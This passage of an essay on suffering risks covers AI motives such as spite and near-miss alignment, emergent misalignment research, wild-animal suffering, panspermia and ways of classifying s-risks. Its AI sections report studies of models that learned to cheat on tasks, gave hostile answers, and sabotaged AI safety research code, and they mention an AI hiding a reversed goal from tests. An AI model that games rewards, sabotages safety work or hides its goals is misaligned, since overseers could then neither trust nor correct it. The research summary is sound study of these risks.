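Distance also favours peace in some ways. Neighbours on Earth fight over land, water and trade routes, but a colony with its own star may have little to gain from conquering another that is decades of travel away. In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, Althaus and colleagues consider it plausible that space settlement will make defence much easier than attack. That would undermine Torres's argument, but it would also protect a colony that tortured its own inhabitants, because attacking the colony to rescue them would be too difficult.

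Even a terrible war between colonies might not cause suffering on the scale of an s-risk. Killing everyone on a planet in seconds would be a catastrophe, but most of the victims would suffer only briefly. A war would be more likely to become an s-risk if it lasted a very long time, if the sides tortured captives or digital minds to force a surrender, or if it spread hatred that outlasted the fighting.

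### How an AI could come to value harm

A cruel AI could arise without anyone designing it to be cruel. DiGiovanni mentions that training could favour AIs that want to harm others, much as evolution seems to have favoured such motives in some humans. The clearest example of such a motive is spite, which means accepting a loss to make someone else worse off. Biologists have studied spite in insects and bacteria as well as people.

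Suppose two AIs compete, each with 10 points, and their developers copy whichever finishes ahead. One gives up 1 point to destroy 3 of the other's. It now leads by 9 points to 7, so the developers copy the spiteful AI, although both AIs would have kept 10 points without the attack. In a competition among a thousand AIs, the same attack would leave the attacker behind 998 others that still have 10 points. Spite is therefore more likely to spread when an AI has few competitors and its success depends on beating them.

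Vengeful motives can also succeed because others learn not to provoke an AI that always retaliates, even when doing so harms its own interests. Such an AI may rarely have to retaliate. If developers reward the AIs that others leave alone, they may end up with AIs that want revenge. An AI could also pick up vengeful behaviour by imitating people. DiGiovanni gives the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which made hostile remarks to some users in 2023.

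The theory behind these examples comes mostly from mathematical models of evolution, and developers can change the conditions AIs are trained under, for example by rewarding total points instead of rank or by using tasks that reward cooperation. A spiteful AI may also have no interest in suffering, since it can hurt a rival by destroying its resources. The danger is greatest when the rival cares about beings that can suffer, because hurting them also hurts the rival.

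### The near miss

A near miss is an attempt to give an AI good values that almost succeeds and therefore produces something very bad. Most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, for example, may cause suffering along the way but has no reason to seek it. If people teach an AI to care about suffering, its goals already involve suffering, so a small mistake can make it try to cause suffering rather than prevent it.

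Suppose an AI scores each possible future as

other goods − w × suffering

where w is the weight its designers want it to give to suffering. If a mistake changes the minus sign to a plus, the AI will try to create as much suffering as it can, to a degree that depends on w. With w at zero, the mistake makes no difference. With w at 1,000, the AI would gain more from one extra unit of suffering than from 999 units of other goods. An AI that people had tried hardest to make compassionate would then be the most dangerous.

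A small version of this mistake happened at OpenAI. *Fine-Tuning GPT-2 from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes training a language model to write text that people rated highly. A bug reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write text that people would rate as badly as possible. This would usually produce nonsense, but the bug also reversed the sign of a training term that compared the model's writing with ordinary language, so the text remained fluent. Raters were told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote little else. The researchers were asleep during the training and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

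The incident was harmless, and they could easily fix the bug and retrain the model. It shows that a reversed sign can produce a system that works competently towards the opposite of its intended goal. Whether a similar mistake could survive in a powerful AI depends on how closely people watch it. A completely reversed goal should show up in early tests, unless the AI hides it, but subtler mistakes may be harder to catch. DiGiovanni mentions an AI that aims to create happy minds but has a mistaken idea of happiness, so it fills the universe with suffering minds.

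The risk of a near miss complicates other efforts to prevent s-risks. DiGiovanni warns that modest progress in AI alignment could move an AI from indifference to almost correct values, which might be worse. Teaching an AI to care about more kinds of beings is similarly risky because a mistake would affect more victims. These are reasons to worry about partial alignment, but they do not show that a fully reliable method would be dangerous.

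### Harmful behaviour from narrow training

Experiments since 2025 have shown that training an AI to misbehave in one narrow way can make it behave badly in many others. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained the language model GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws without mentioning them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model gave none. Some answers claimed that AIs should enslave humans.

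The model did not become hostile when the requests in the training examples explained that the flawed code was for a computer security class. One plausible explanation is that the original training taught the model to act like someone who secretly harms the people asking for help, and that it kept acting this way on other subjects. Researchers at OpenAI later reported evidence for this kind of explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They found a pattern of activity inside the model linked to a "toxic" character, and could undo most of the damage with a few hundred examples of good behaviour.

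Developers could also cause the problem without deliberately choosing harmful examples. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in other ways. In one test, it tried to sabotage code for AI safety research 12 per cent of the time.

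These results make it more plausible that an AI could acquire harmful aims that nobody chose, but they are weaker evidence that it would aim to cause suffering. A model can give a hostile answer without planning to act on it, and an AI that aims to rule humans or sabotage research might be indifferent to how anyone feels. To test for a motive to cause suffering, researchers would have to offer a model several ways to reach the same result, each causing a different amount of suffering, and see whether it consistently chose the ones that caused more.

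## Natural suffering, and the spread of wildlife to other planets

Wild animals starve, fall ill, pick up parasites and are killed by predators even where there are no humans. In a natural s-risk, suffering like this already exists on a great many planets, or arises there without anyone bringing it. Wildlife on Earth alone, like factory farming, falls short of Baumann's standard for an s-risk.

How seriously to take this risk depends on how much wild animals suffer and how many planets have wildlife. There is some evidence, mostly indirect, about animal suffering, and almost none about animals on other planets.

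### Most wild animals die very young

The biologist Richard Dawkins described the suffering in nature each year as "beyond all decent contemplation", in a passage that opens Tomasik's essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering*. Most animals are much smaller than an elephant or a gazelle and die before adulthood. Many people have a happier picture of nature. Horta (2010), in *Debunking the Idyllic View of Natural Processes*, thinks this is partly because they imagine adult elephants, whales and tigers, which have few predators, or a gazelle that grazes for years before a lion catches it.

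Suppose a female fish lays 1,000 eggs over her life, and the population stays about the same size from one generation to the next. On average, two of her offspring will survive to breed, replacing her and her mate, and the other 998 will die before breeding.

Many species produce far more young than this. *Towards Welfare Biology* (Ng, 1995) reprints a table of how many offspring different animals have in one breeding season.

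| Animal | Offspring in one breeding season |
|---|---|
| Starling | 4–6 eggs |
| Bullfrog | 6,000–20,000 eggs |
| American lobster | 8,500 eggs |
| Eastern oyster | 500,000–1,000,000 eggs |

Laying more eggs doesn't change the basic result. Horta uses a standard equation for population growth:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

Here N is the number of animals, r depends on how fast they reproduce, and K is the largest number their environment can support. When N reaches K, the part in brackets is zero and the population stops growing, whatever r is. A fish that lays 2,000 eggs instead of 1,000 will therefore still leave two breeding offspring on average, and 1,998 of her young will die early.

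Biologists call the strategy of having many young and investing little in each "r-selection". The opposite strategy, "K-selection", is to have a few young and look after them, as elephants and humans do. Horta accepts that many species combine the two. But invertebrates, fish and amphibians mostly have many young, and these animals vastly outnumber mammals and birds.

### What early deaths do and don't prove

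The arithmetic shows that most animals die before they can breed. To conclude that nature contains more suffering than happiness, one also has to know how many of them could feel anything when they died, how painful their deaths were, and how much pleasure they had felt beforehand.

For the fish with 1,000 eggs, suffering predominates if

998 × q × s > 2 × h

where q is the share of the young that become sentient before they die, s is the average amount by which suffering exceeds pleasure in their short lives, and h is the amount by which happiness exceeds suffering in an adult's whole life. If a tenth of the young become sentient, about 100 short, bad lives have to be weighed against two long ones. Suffering predominates if each adult life is less than about 50 times as good as each short life is bad. It also predominates if the adults' lives are bad too.

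All three quantities are uncertain. Many eggs die before they hatch, or before they have enough of a nervous system to feel anything. *Three preconditions for helping wild animals at scale* cites recent reviews that found sentience is more likely than people commonly assume in many groups of fish and invertebrates, but evidence that an adult fish feels pain doesn't show whether a larva a few days old does. Deaths also vary in length, since a larger fish may swallow a hatchling in an instant, whereas starvation is slow. A young animal that has fed well for several weeks may have enjoyed that time.

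Horta argues that the numbers are large enough to overcome these doubts. He considers the Atlantic cod in the Gulf of Maine and assumes there are a million adults, each laying 2 million eggs at a time. He then makes what he regards as very cautious assumptions: one egg in ten develops into a young fish, there is a one-in-ten chance that such fish are sentient, and each suffers for only ten seconds before it dies. The expected suffering each time the cod reproduce is

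2 trillion × 0.1 × 0.1 × 10 seconds = 200 billion seconds

or more than 6,300 years. (This counts every cod as an egg-layer. If half are male, the result is about 3,200 years.)

That is a great deal of suffering for one species in one area, but the calculation leaves out the happiness that the suffering is supposed to exceed. In a year, a million adult cod live a million years between them. Even if they too have only a one-in-ten chance of being sentient, that is an expected 100,000 years of experience. If the cod breed once a year, there are about 30 seconds of adult life for every second that a young fish spends dying. Suffering would still predominate if dying were, second for second, more than 30 times as bad as adult life is good. That could well be true of being eaten alive, but we can't tell from the number of eggs.

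### Ng's evolutionary argument and its correction

The economist Ng tried to find a more general answer. He proposed a new science, "welfare biology", to study how well animals' lives go, and measured an animal's welfare as its enjoyment minus its suffering. He thought an animal that avoids starvation and finds a mate probably has a good life overall, while one that dies before mating probably doesn't.

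Ng supported this with an argument from evolution. Animals that enjoy eating and hate being injured are more likely to survive, so natural selection favours both kinds of feeling. But feelings use energy. Ng assumed that enjoyment and suffering take equal amounts of energy to produce, and that each extra unit of either takes more energy than the last. He concluded that total suffering would then exceed total enjoyment, and named this the "Buddhist Premise".

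Twenty-four years later, Ng helped to retract this conclusion. In *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, Groff and Ng (2019) found a mistake in the original proof. The corrected model gave no reason to expect either suffering or enjoyment to dominate.

The reason is that two effects work in opposite directions. If more animals fail to breed for each one that succeeds, more animals suffer. But suffering also uses more of the species' resources, because more animals have to produce it, so natural selection should favour making it milder. Ng noticed the second effect in 1995 and called it a kind of "God-made fairness" between species, but he wrongly thought it was always too small to matter.

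Its size depends on how quickly feelings become more expensive. Write E for the enjoyment of an animal that succeeds and S for the suffering of one that fails. In the model, the most efficient arrangement is the one in which a little more spending on each failing animal's suffering would add n times as much feeling as the same spending on the successful animal's enjoyment. If the strength of a feeling is its cost raised to some power a, between 0 and 1, this gives

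S = E ÷ n^(a/(1 − a))

With 100 failures for every success, the results are very different for different values of a.

| Value of a | Suffering of each failing animal | Total suffering of all 100 | Which predominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | E ÷ 10 | 10 × E | Suffering |
| 1/2 | E ÷ 100 | E | Neither |
| 3/4 | E ÷ 1,000,000 | E ÷ 10,000 | Enjoyment |

Nobody has measured the value of a, or knows whether the cost of feelings follows this kind of rule. Groff and Ng therefore recommend a more agnostic view of nature than the 1995 paper took.

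A forum post from February 2026, *Don’t overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments*, gives several reasons why suffering needn't become milder when it is common, so the correction shouldn't be taken as good news about wild animals. Birds and crocodiles very often kill baby sea turtles, but those that survive may live for another 50 to 80 years and need to protect their limbs. Natural selection works through the survivors, so the babies should feel pain as sharply as an animal with a long life ahead of it, even though most of them die young. The argument for milder suffering is more plausible for adult mayflies, which live for a day or two and gain little by learning from an injury.

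Hunger is another exception. An injury can teach an animal to avoid something in future, but hunger has to make it look for food each time it needs to eat. An animal that got used to being hungry would stop looking. Some suffering also has no use, such as arthritis in old animals or the pain from internal parasites that the host can't remove. Natural selection does little to eliminate it as long as the animal can still breed. No equally common condition leaves animals uselessly happy, because an animal in permanent bliss would probably neglect to eat.

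### The case for a better view of wild lives

Some philosophers think the gloomy view of wild animals' lives is much more widespread than the evidence justifies. Veit and Heather Browning argued in a 2023 paper that no empirical evidence supports the common assumption that wild animals lead lives of terrible suffering, as Veit recalls in *The Role of Emotional Suffering in the Animal Kingdom* (2025). They argued that the debate needs much more data, and didn't claim that wild lives are wonderful.

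Veit himself describes suffering in nature as widespread and heartbreaking. He thinks fear, anger and even something like depression help animals survive, for instance by keeping a hunted animal in its burrow. But he doesn't conclude that these emotions make animals' lives happier in the long run, because natural selection favours successful reproduction whether or not it is pleasant.

In *Suffering and Meaning in the Lives of Wild Animals*, Gardner (2022) argues that wild animals' lives can be meaningful and that this meaning can offset their suffering. If she is right, adding up an animal's pleasures and pains leaves out something good about its life. The argument is easier to accept for a wolf raising her cubs than for a lobster larva that lives for three days, and there are far more larvae than wolves.

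*The Unproven (And Unprovable) Case For Net Wild Animal Suffering*, a reply to Tomasik, makes the more basic objection that pessimists concentrate on the worst moments of animals' lives, and that nobody can say how many hours of eating grass would make up for five minutes of being eaten alive. Optimists can't make that comparison either, and the reply doesn't claim that wild lives are good overall. Wild Animal Initiative's *Core Concepts* also stresses how uncertain researchers are about which animals' lives contain more bad than good.

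The claim that suffering predominates in nature is plausible but unproven. Spreading wildlife to other planets could be an s-risk even if the claim is false, because none of the definitions subtracts happiness from suffering. If a thousand planets had wildlife like Earth's, they would contain about a thousand times as much suffering as Earth's wildlife does, even if most of the animals enjoyed their lives. The balance of happiness and suffering does matter a great deal to the separate question of whether those planets would be better off lifeless.

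### Are there animals on other planets?

Baumann considers natural s-risks less worrying than incidental or agential ones. Nobody has observed alien life, so there is no evidence that wild-animal suffering, or anything like it, is common in the universe. He also sees little reason to expect a new source of natural suffering to appear on an astronomical scale.

A planet with no visible civilisation could still have sentient life. DiGiovanni points out that none of its sentient beings might be intelligent enough to build a radio or a spacecraft. Earth was in this position for hundreds of millions of years, including the age of the dinosaurs.

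Beings without advanced technology may also be worse off than those with it, since they can't produce medicine or a reliable supply of food. If civilisations are rare but animals are common, much of the universe's suffering could be in places where no one can tell others about it.

DiGiovanni cites an estimate that potentially billions of planets in the Milky Way could sustain life. A cautious estimate based on data from NASA's Kepler space telescope is about 300 million, counting only rocky planets around stars roughly like the Sun. In these estimates, "habitable" means little more than that liquid water could exist on the surface, not that the planet has water or life.

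On the cautious estimate, if one habitable planet in 300,000 had wildlife like Earth's, the Milky Way would have a thousand such planets. That would meet Baumann's standard for an s-risk, which is several orders of magnitude more suffering than today. The fraction could easily be higher, but it could also be so low that Earth is the only planet in the galaxy with animals.

Our own existence doesn't help to decide between these possibilities, because anyone who asks how common animals are must live on a planet where animals evolved, whether there are a billion such planets or only one. Baumann is therefore right that there is no positive evidence of vast natural suffering. But the evidence against it is weak too, since telescopes can't yet show whether planets around other stars have animals.

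### Why nobody might help

Suppose people, or their descendants, find a planet full of suffering animals and have the technology to help. DiGiovanni suggests they might not help, because they are indifferent, have other priorities, or fear making things worse. These are also the main reasons people do so little for wild animals today.

Indifference could last a long time because people tend to feel less responsible for suffering they didn't cause, such as suffering from a drought rather than on a factory farm. But people may also care less about suffering when they think they can't do anything about it. If so, DiGiovanni expects concern to grow as people become more able to help. There is little evidence yet about which tendency is stronger. Governments vaccinate wild foxes and raccoons against rabies, for example, but mainly to protect people, pets and livestock.

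Even people who care about wild animal suffering might prefer to spend their resources on their own civilisation, or believe that untouched nature should stay that way. The second attitude has a long history on Earth. Sandler and Palmer (2025) observe in *The emerging movement against wild animal suffering* that conservation has traditionally focused on species, ecological communities and natural processes rather than individual animals. A conservationist can therefore consider a forest healthy even though most animals born in it soon starve.

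Horta objects that people already interfere with nature all the time. They clear land for farms and reshape habitats to save rare species, and they would certainly interfere if humans were starving. He thinks it is a prejudice in favour of our own species to accept such action for human purposes but not for the animals' sake. This is a good reply to someone who opposes interfering with nature only when the aim is to help wild animals. It is less effective against someone who would leave a distant planet entirely alone, because people are not already interfering there.

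The fear of making things worse is often reasonable. Ecosystems are complicated, and Wild Animal Initiative's *Ensuring positive outcomes when managing wildlife for welfare* (2026) warns that an intervention may have unforeseen indirect effects. Suppose a vaccine allows 10 per cent more adult fish to survive, and each female still lays 1,000 eggs. There will be about 10 per cent more eggs, and about 10 per cent more young fish that die early. The vaccine helps the adults but may increase total suffering.

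For this reason, some people are more interested in lowering birth rates. Ng gives an example with one adult that produces ten young, of which three survive. If each survivor's life is worth 2 units of welfare and each early death is worth −1, the total is

3 × 2 − 7 × 1 = −1

If the adult produces only five young and two survive, the total is

2 × 2 − 3 × 1 = +1

Fewer animals survive, but far fewer die early. Ng even found that in a standard mathematical model of competing species, lower birth rates needn't reduce the number of animals once populations settle. A real ecosystem might behave quite differently, and nobody has tried anything like this across a whole planet.

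DiGiovanni expects this fear to become less important as AI helps people predict what an intervention will do. Indifference and a preference for untouched nature could persist however much technology improves, so they seem more likely to let natural suffering continue for millions of years.

Another risk of helping is that people would have to settle space to relieve suffering on distant planets, which DiGiovanni notes would also give them the power to cause suffering there. If people are going to settle space anyway, he therefore prefers to make them more willing to help, but he doesn't recommend settling it for the animals' sake.

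### Is it a "risk" if it is already happening?

For suffering that already exists, Baumann takes the risk to be that people fail to help. A simpler defence of the word "risk" is that it can also describe uncertainty about existing facts. A doctor can talk about the risk that a patient has cancer, even though the patient either has it already or doesn't. Similarly, nobody knows whether other planets have suffering animals, so we can talk about the risk that they do.

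These two ways of using the word lead to different estimates. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that natural suffering exists on a vast scale within reach, and a 50 per cent chance that people who found it would leave it alone. The risk is 10 per cent if the suffering only has to exist, but 5 per cent if people must also fail to relieve it, as in Baumann's use. Baumann's use is better for deciding what to do, but it oddly implies that a universe full of suffering would contain no s-risk if nobody could ever reach the suffering. It also makes the outcome depend on what agents choose not to do, which is awkward for a category that is supposed to involve no agents.

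People could prevent only part of such suffering. If they travelled at half the speed of light to a planet 1,000 light years away, they would arrive after 2,000 years and could not prevent anything the animals had suffered before then.

### When people spread the wildlife

If people bring wildlife to a lifeless planet, the animals there may starve and fall ill just as they would if life had arisen there naturally. But people would have caused this suffering as a by-product of another goal, so Baumann classifies the spread of wildlife by humans as an incidental s-risk. He gives terraforming as an example.

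DiGiovanni imagines people seeding planets throughout the accessible universe without protecting the animals that evolve there. He suggests that each planet would then, on average, repeat the suffering of Earth's evolutionary history.

He doubts that most future civilisations would have much reason to create biological life, since digital minds may be cheaper and more useful. But people who value wild nature for its own sake wouldn't accept a computer program as a substitute for a forest. They might consider a galaxy full of living planets worth the suffering, or not think about the suffering at all.

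Terraforming means changing a planet so that life from Earth can survive there. Scientists and space enthusiasts have mostly proposed it for Mars, where it would involve warming the planet, thickening its air and establishing microbes and plants. Christopher McKay, a NASA scientist, has suggested that the warming might take about a century, but that plants would need something like 100,000 years to make the air breathable. Others doubt that terraforming Mars is possible with present technology, because the planet doesn't seem to have enough accessible carbon dioxide.

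Once a terraformed planet had breathable air, settlers could bring sentient animals instead of waiting for them to evolve. That makes terraforming the quickest way to spread wild-animal suffering, but also the easiest to control, since the settlers could choose which species to introduce. An s-risk would require thousands of projects the size of terraforming Mars. The surface of Mars is about as large as all the dry land on Earth, so filling it with similar wildlife would roughly double the number of land animals.

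Directed panspermia means deliberately sending living organisms to other planets or star systems. The biologist Francis Crick and the chemist Leslie Orgel made the idea well known in 1973, when they suggested that another civilisation might have started life on Earth this way. Others have since proposed that humans should do it. In his "Genesis project" of 2016, the physicist Claudius Gros described small robotic craft that would carry a gene laboratory and make microbes when they reached a suitable planet.

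The microbes would then have to survive, spread and evolve into something that can suffer. On Earth, this took most of the planet's history.

| Event on Earth | Approximate time ago |
|---|---|
| The planet forms | 4.5 billion years |
| Microbes leave the oldest widely accepted traces | 3.5 billion years |
| Oxygen builds up in the air | 2.4 billion years |
| Complex cells, with a nucleus, are present | 1.6 billion years or more |
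| Animals appear | 600 million years or more |
| Most of the main animal groups appear | 540–500 million years |

On Earth, the first animals appeared nearly 3 billion years after the first microbes. Evolution on another planet could take longer, or might never produce animals. It could also be faster, and any suffering could begin sooner, because the senders could start with more complex organisms. Gros wanted to include complex single-celled organisms like those that lived on Earth before animals became common, which he thought could save 3 to 4 billion years of evolution.

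Accidental contamination may be hard to avoid. Spacecraft can carry microbes, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires countries to avoid harmful contamination of other worlds, which is partly why space agencies clean their landers. Private missions can be less careful. In 2019, an Israeli lander crashed on the Moon carrying thousands of dried tardigrades, microscopic animals that can survive extreme conditions in a dormant state. The Moon has no liquid water, so they can't grow or breed there.

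Contamination would produce suffering animals only if stray microbes reached a place where they could live and then went through the same long evolution as deliberately sent ones. Mars and the icy moons of Jupiter and Saturn are poor candidates. The danger would be greater if a civilisation carelessly sent large numbers of probes to habitable planets around other stars. Each probe might have only a tiny chance of establishing life, but there could be millions of them.

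### Should anyone spread life?

People who favor spreading life often start from the belief that life is valuable in itself. Horta describes several such views, which find this value in living things, in ecosystems or in the variety of species. On these views, a planet covered in microbes is better than bare rock, even if nothing on it ever feels anything. Spreading life to many planets would also probably help it survive, since a single disaster could end life that exists on only one. And some seeded planets might eventually produce intelligent beings with lives worth living.

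In *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation*, the philosopher Gary O'Brien argues against sending microbes to start life on other planets. Evolution takes so long that the senders would almost certainly never see the results, so the mission would need some justification other than human benefit. O'Brien considers the values it might promote and concludes that the likely suffering of any animals that evolved gives us strong moral reasons not to begin.

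In *The Cosmic Significance of Directed Panspermia*, Oskari Sivula thinks seeding planets with life could be extremely good or extremely bad, depending on which theory of value is correct and how common life is in our part of the universe. If life is very rare, someone who values it for its own sake has a strong reason to spread it. If it is common, another living planet adds less, and the introduced organisms might destroy life that was already there. Sivula also considers wild-animal suffering as an objection to seeding planets.

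Marko Kovic looks at space settlement more broadly in *Risks of space colonization* (2021). He calls it humanity's best hope of long-term survival, but warns that it could cause far more harm than all the good humanity might achieve. He wants international rules in place before settlement begins, and doubts that governments will agree on them in time. Such rules would matter especially for directed panspermia, because a single wealthy group could launch a mission without anyone else's consent, and nobody could recall the microbes once they had begun to spread.

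People who disagree about whether happiness or suffering predominates in nature might still agree not to spread wildlife to other planets. The 2026 forum post on evolutionary arguments observes that even someone who thinks happiness predominates should be able to find a better use for the future than copying nature. A process in which most animals die young is an inefficient way to create happy beings. Tomasik, who thinks suffering plausibly predominates, wants future generations to think carefully before taking ecosystems to places that have none.

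People who value wild nature for its own sake would not be part of this agreement, because no happier alternative would give them what they want. They would have to decide how much suffering to accept for a living planet. At an exchange rate of 1, the answer depends on whether happiness outweighs suffering there, which is disputed. At a very high exchange rate, even a planet where most animals enjoyed their lives could contain too much suffering to justify creating it.

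If microbes sent to other planets today would take a billion years to produce animals, waiting a thousand years to do research first would delay the result by only one part in a million. In that time, people might learn which animals can suffer, how common life is, and whether they could protect the creatures they created. A supporter of panspermia could reply that humanity might not last another thousand years, and that life from Earth would then lose its chance to spread. But this is a reason to hurry only for someone already confident that the new worlds would be good.

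## Cases that fit more than one category

Baumann's three kinds of s-risk differ in whether an agent's action caused the suffering and whether the agent wanted it. An s-risk is natural if no agent's action caused the suffering, incidental if an agent caused it without wanting it, and agential if an agent caused it and wanted it, either for its own sake or as a means to something else.

Several agents may contribute to the suffering, so the table below refers to the one that causes it most directly. An AI that torments people counts as the agent even if its designers meant well.

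| Case | Did an agent's action bring the suffering about? | Did the agent want the suffering? | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital workers that suffer | Yes | No, but painful training is a harder case | Incidental |
| A research simulation containing minds | Yes | No, unless the research is about pain | Incidental |
| A violent game with sentient characters | Yes | Depends on the player | Incidental or agential |
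| A threat carried out | Yes | Yes, as a means | Agential |
| A near-miss AI that mistakes suffering for happiness | Yes | Unclear | Agential, according to DiGiovanni |
| Terraforming that spreads wildlife | Yes | No | Incidental |
| Alien wildlife that nobody has found | No | No | Natural |
| Wildlife that a civilisation could help but doesn't | No, but it could reduce the suffering | Usually no | Natural |

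The threat, terraforming and the undiscovered wildlife each fit one category, but violent entertainment could be incidental or agential, depending on what its audience wants. Baumann treats it as incidental and gives public executions as an example, but people attended those for different reasons. Someone who wanted excitement might have been satisfied with a convincing actor, while someone who wanted to see a murderer suffer would not have been. The players of a violent game with sentient characters could differ in the same way.

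### Pain as a means

Whether suffering is useful to an agent isn't enough to distinguish incidental s-risks from agential ones. Baumann treats the pain a digital worker learns from as incidental, even though it looks like a means to an end, and does the same with experiments whose suffering he calls "instrumental for information gain". But DiGiovanni includes AIs with suffering as an "instrumental goal" among the causes of agential s-risks.

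A more precise distinction comes from the doctrine of double effect, which philosophers usually trace to Thomas Aquinas. Under this doctrine, causing harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end can be permissible, even when causing the same harm as a means to that end would be wrong. In a standard example, one pilot bombs a weapons factory, knowing the explosion will kill people who live nearby. Another pilot bombs the same people to frighten their government into surrendering. If the residents had left the day before, the first pilot's plan would still work, but the second pilot's would fail.

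We can test s-risks in a similar way by supposing that the victims can't suffer and that everybody knows it. A mine would produce just as much with workers that felt nothing, and a terraformed planet would be just as green, but a threat to torture unfeeling programs would not work.

It matters that everybody knows this, because a threatener strictly needs only to make the target believe that the victims will suffer. The pilot who bombs residents could similarly say that he needs them only to seem dead until the war ends. Few people would accept this excuse, since in practice he makes them seem dead by killing them. Likewise, a threatener that tortures minds to prove it is serious intends their suffering, even if a perfect fake would have worked as well.

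How to classify painful training depends on the pain's role in learning. If the program would learn just as well without the pain, the pain is a side effect, and Baumann's classification is right. If the program learns because the signal hurts, and the engineer knows this and relies on it, the pain is an intended means.

That engineer is in much the same position as Matt in the *Black Mirror* story or an overseer with a whip. DiGiovanni likewise doesn't count corporal punishment among the unintentional suffering caused by slavery.

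An engineer who doesn't know that a program can feel pain can't intend to hurt it. Suffering caused by a training method could begin as incidental and become agential if the company discovers that the method hurts the program and continues because the pain makes the program work better. The companies that Metzinger expects to want suffering belong in the agential category by this test of intent.

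The test is harder to apply if functionalism is true and pain consists entirely of a certain process in the program, because it may then be impossible to remove the pain and keep the process. But an engineer could still rely on a learning rule without thinking of it as painful, so we can ask what the engineer believed and was relying on.

None of this makes incidental suffering excusable. The doctrine of double effect also requires the good end to be important enough to justify the harm. An owner who makes a trillion workers miserable to save 5 per cent on costs would not meet that condition.

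The distinction still matters in practice because agents that want suffering have a reason to keep it going. Matt would have had to find something else Greta couldn't bear if she had come to enjoy solitude. If digital miners got used to their conditions and stopped suffering, however, their owner would have no reason to make those conditions worse. Painful training is again a mixed case, since an engineer might make a penalty harsher if it stopped working.

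### An AI that mistakes suffering for happiness

According to DiGiovanni, a near-miss AI with a flawed idea of happiness could create suffering minds "intentionally". The AI would intend to put minds into a particular state, but it is less clear that it would intend them to suffer, because it wouldn't recognise that state as suffering.

We don't usually say people intend everything they unknowingly do. If somebody swaps a painkiller for poison and a nurse unknowingly injects a patient with it, she intends to give the injection but not to poison anyone. By the same reasoning, the harm the AI causes is an accident, which would make the s-risk incidental.

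But the AI would respond to alternatives differently from an ordinary incidental agent. A mine owner would probably accept painless workers if they cost the same and worked as well. The AI would reject contented minds because they would fail by its own measure. It would also create as many suffering minds as it could, whereas the mine owner only needs enough workers to run the mine. DiGiovanni's choice of category therefore makes sense for predicting what the AI will do.

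How far the AI resembles a sadist depends on the kind of mistake it has made. If it wants minds to be happy in the ordinary sense but has a false belief about which minds are happy, better evidence could change its behaviour, just as a laboratory report would stop the nurse. If its goal is to produce whatever scores high on its flawed measure of happiness, evidence about suffering would make no difference.

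An AI with a reversed goal is easier to classify. It aims at suffering, so the s-risk is agential even though the designers wanted the opposite. Their mistake matters for understanding how the harm could have been avoided, but it doesn't change the category.

### Leaving suffering alone

If a civilisation finds suffering animals on another planet and leaves them alone, it hasn't caused their suffering, but whether the suffering continues depends on its choice. DiGiovanni's guide reflects both facts. He defines a natural s-risk as one that occurs without the intervention of agents, but his summary attributes natural s-risks to future civilisations that don't prioritise reducing suffering.

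The philosophical question here is whether doing harm is worse than allowing it. In the doctoral thesis *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, Unruh argues that the reason against doing harm is stronger than the reason against allowing it. If this is right, a civilisation has a stronger reason not to seed a planet with suffering animals than to rescue animals that evolved there. That supports Baumann's decision to put terraforming and untouched wildlife in different categories. Someone who judges actions only by their results would see no moral difference between the two cases if the suffering and the sacrifice needed to prevent it were the same.

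Unruh also discusses the difficult case of "letting oneself do harm". Suppose a civilisation launches a million probes to seed distant planets, learns a century later that the animals there will probably suffer, and decides not to recall the probes. The civilisation is only allowing the probes to continue, but it also launched them. The s-risk is incidental because an agent's earlier action brings the suffering about. A neighbouring civilisation that could also stop the probes, but had no part in launching them, merely allows the harm.

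Agents who offset a risk of harm are also hard to classify. A civilisation might seed one planet with wildlife and relieve as much suffering on another planet as the new animals would experience. Total suffering would be no higher, but the animals on the seeded planet would suffer because of what the civilisation did.

People who study disasters have a related objection to the word "natural". The blog post *On extinction risk, commons risk, and “natural” disasters* refers to research on how human action and inaction turn natural hazards into disasters. An earthquake that might harm nobody in an empty desert can kill thousands in a city with badly built houses. The comparison with wildlife is imperfect, because people built the houses but nobody made the alien animals vulnerable. Still, it suggests that someone may be responsible for harm even when its cause is natural.

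A different classification, from work on existential risk, includes failures to help. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024) sort vulnerabilities by whether they are built into human nature or our location in space and time, exist because nobody acts, result from insufficient or badly specified action, or were created on purpose. Applied to s-risks, this would separate wildlife that nobody can reach from wildlife that somebody could help. The extra category seems worth having because people have a decision to make only about the wildlife they could help.

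Someone can also want suffering without causing it. A cruel ruler might find a planet of starving animals and enjoy watching them. If he only watches, the s-risk is still natural. If he posts guards to keep rescuers away, he prolongs the suffering, and the suffering from then on is agential. If conservationists kept rescuers away to protect untouched nature, the suffering they prolonged would be incidental.

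### Where the authors draw the lines

In his talk for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Daniel separates three sources of s-risks: evil intent, accident and conflict. He is answering the objection that s-risks are unlikely because they would require somebody evil, so he cares most about whether anyone values suffering for its own sake. Matt makes Greta suffer deliberately, but Daniel says Matt has no evil intent because he doesn't value her suffering for its own sake. Natural suffering isn't relevant to the objection, so the division doesn't include it.

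Daniel and Baumann differ mainly in how they classify threats. Daniel would put a carried-out threat under conflict, whereas Baumann puts it under agential s-risks, together with sadism and hatred. Daniel has a good reason to separate threats from sadism, because a threatener might switch to something harmless if it worked as well, as in the proposal for surrogate goals, but a sadist wouldn't. Baumann's grouping highlights that threateners and sadists both have a reason to make their victims suffer more.

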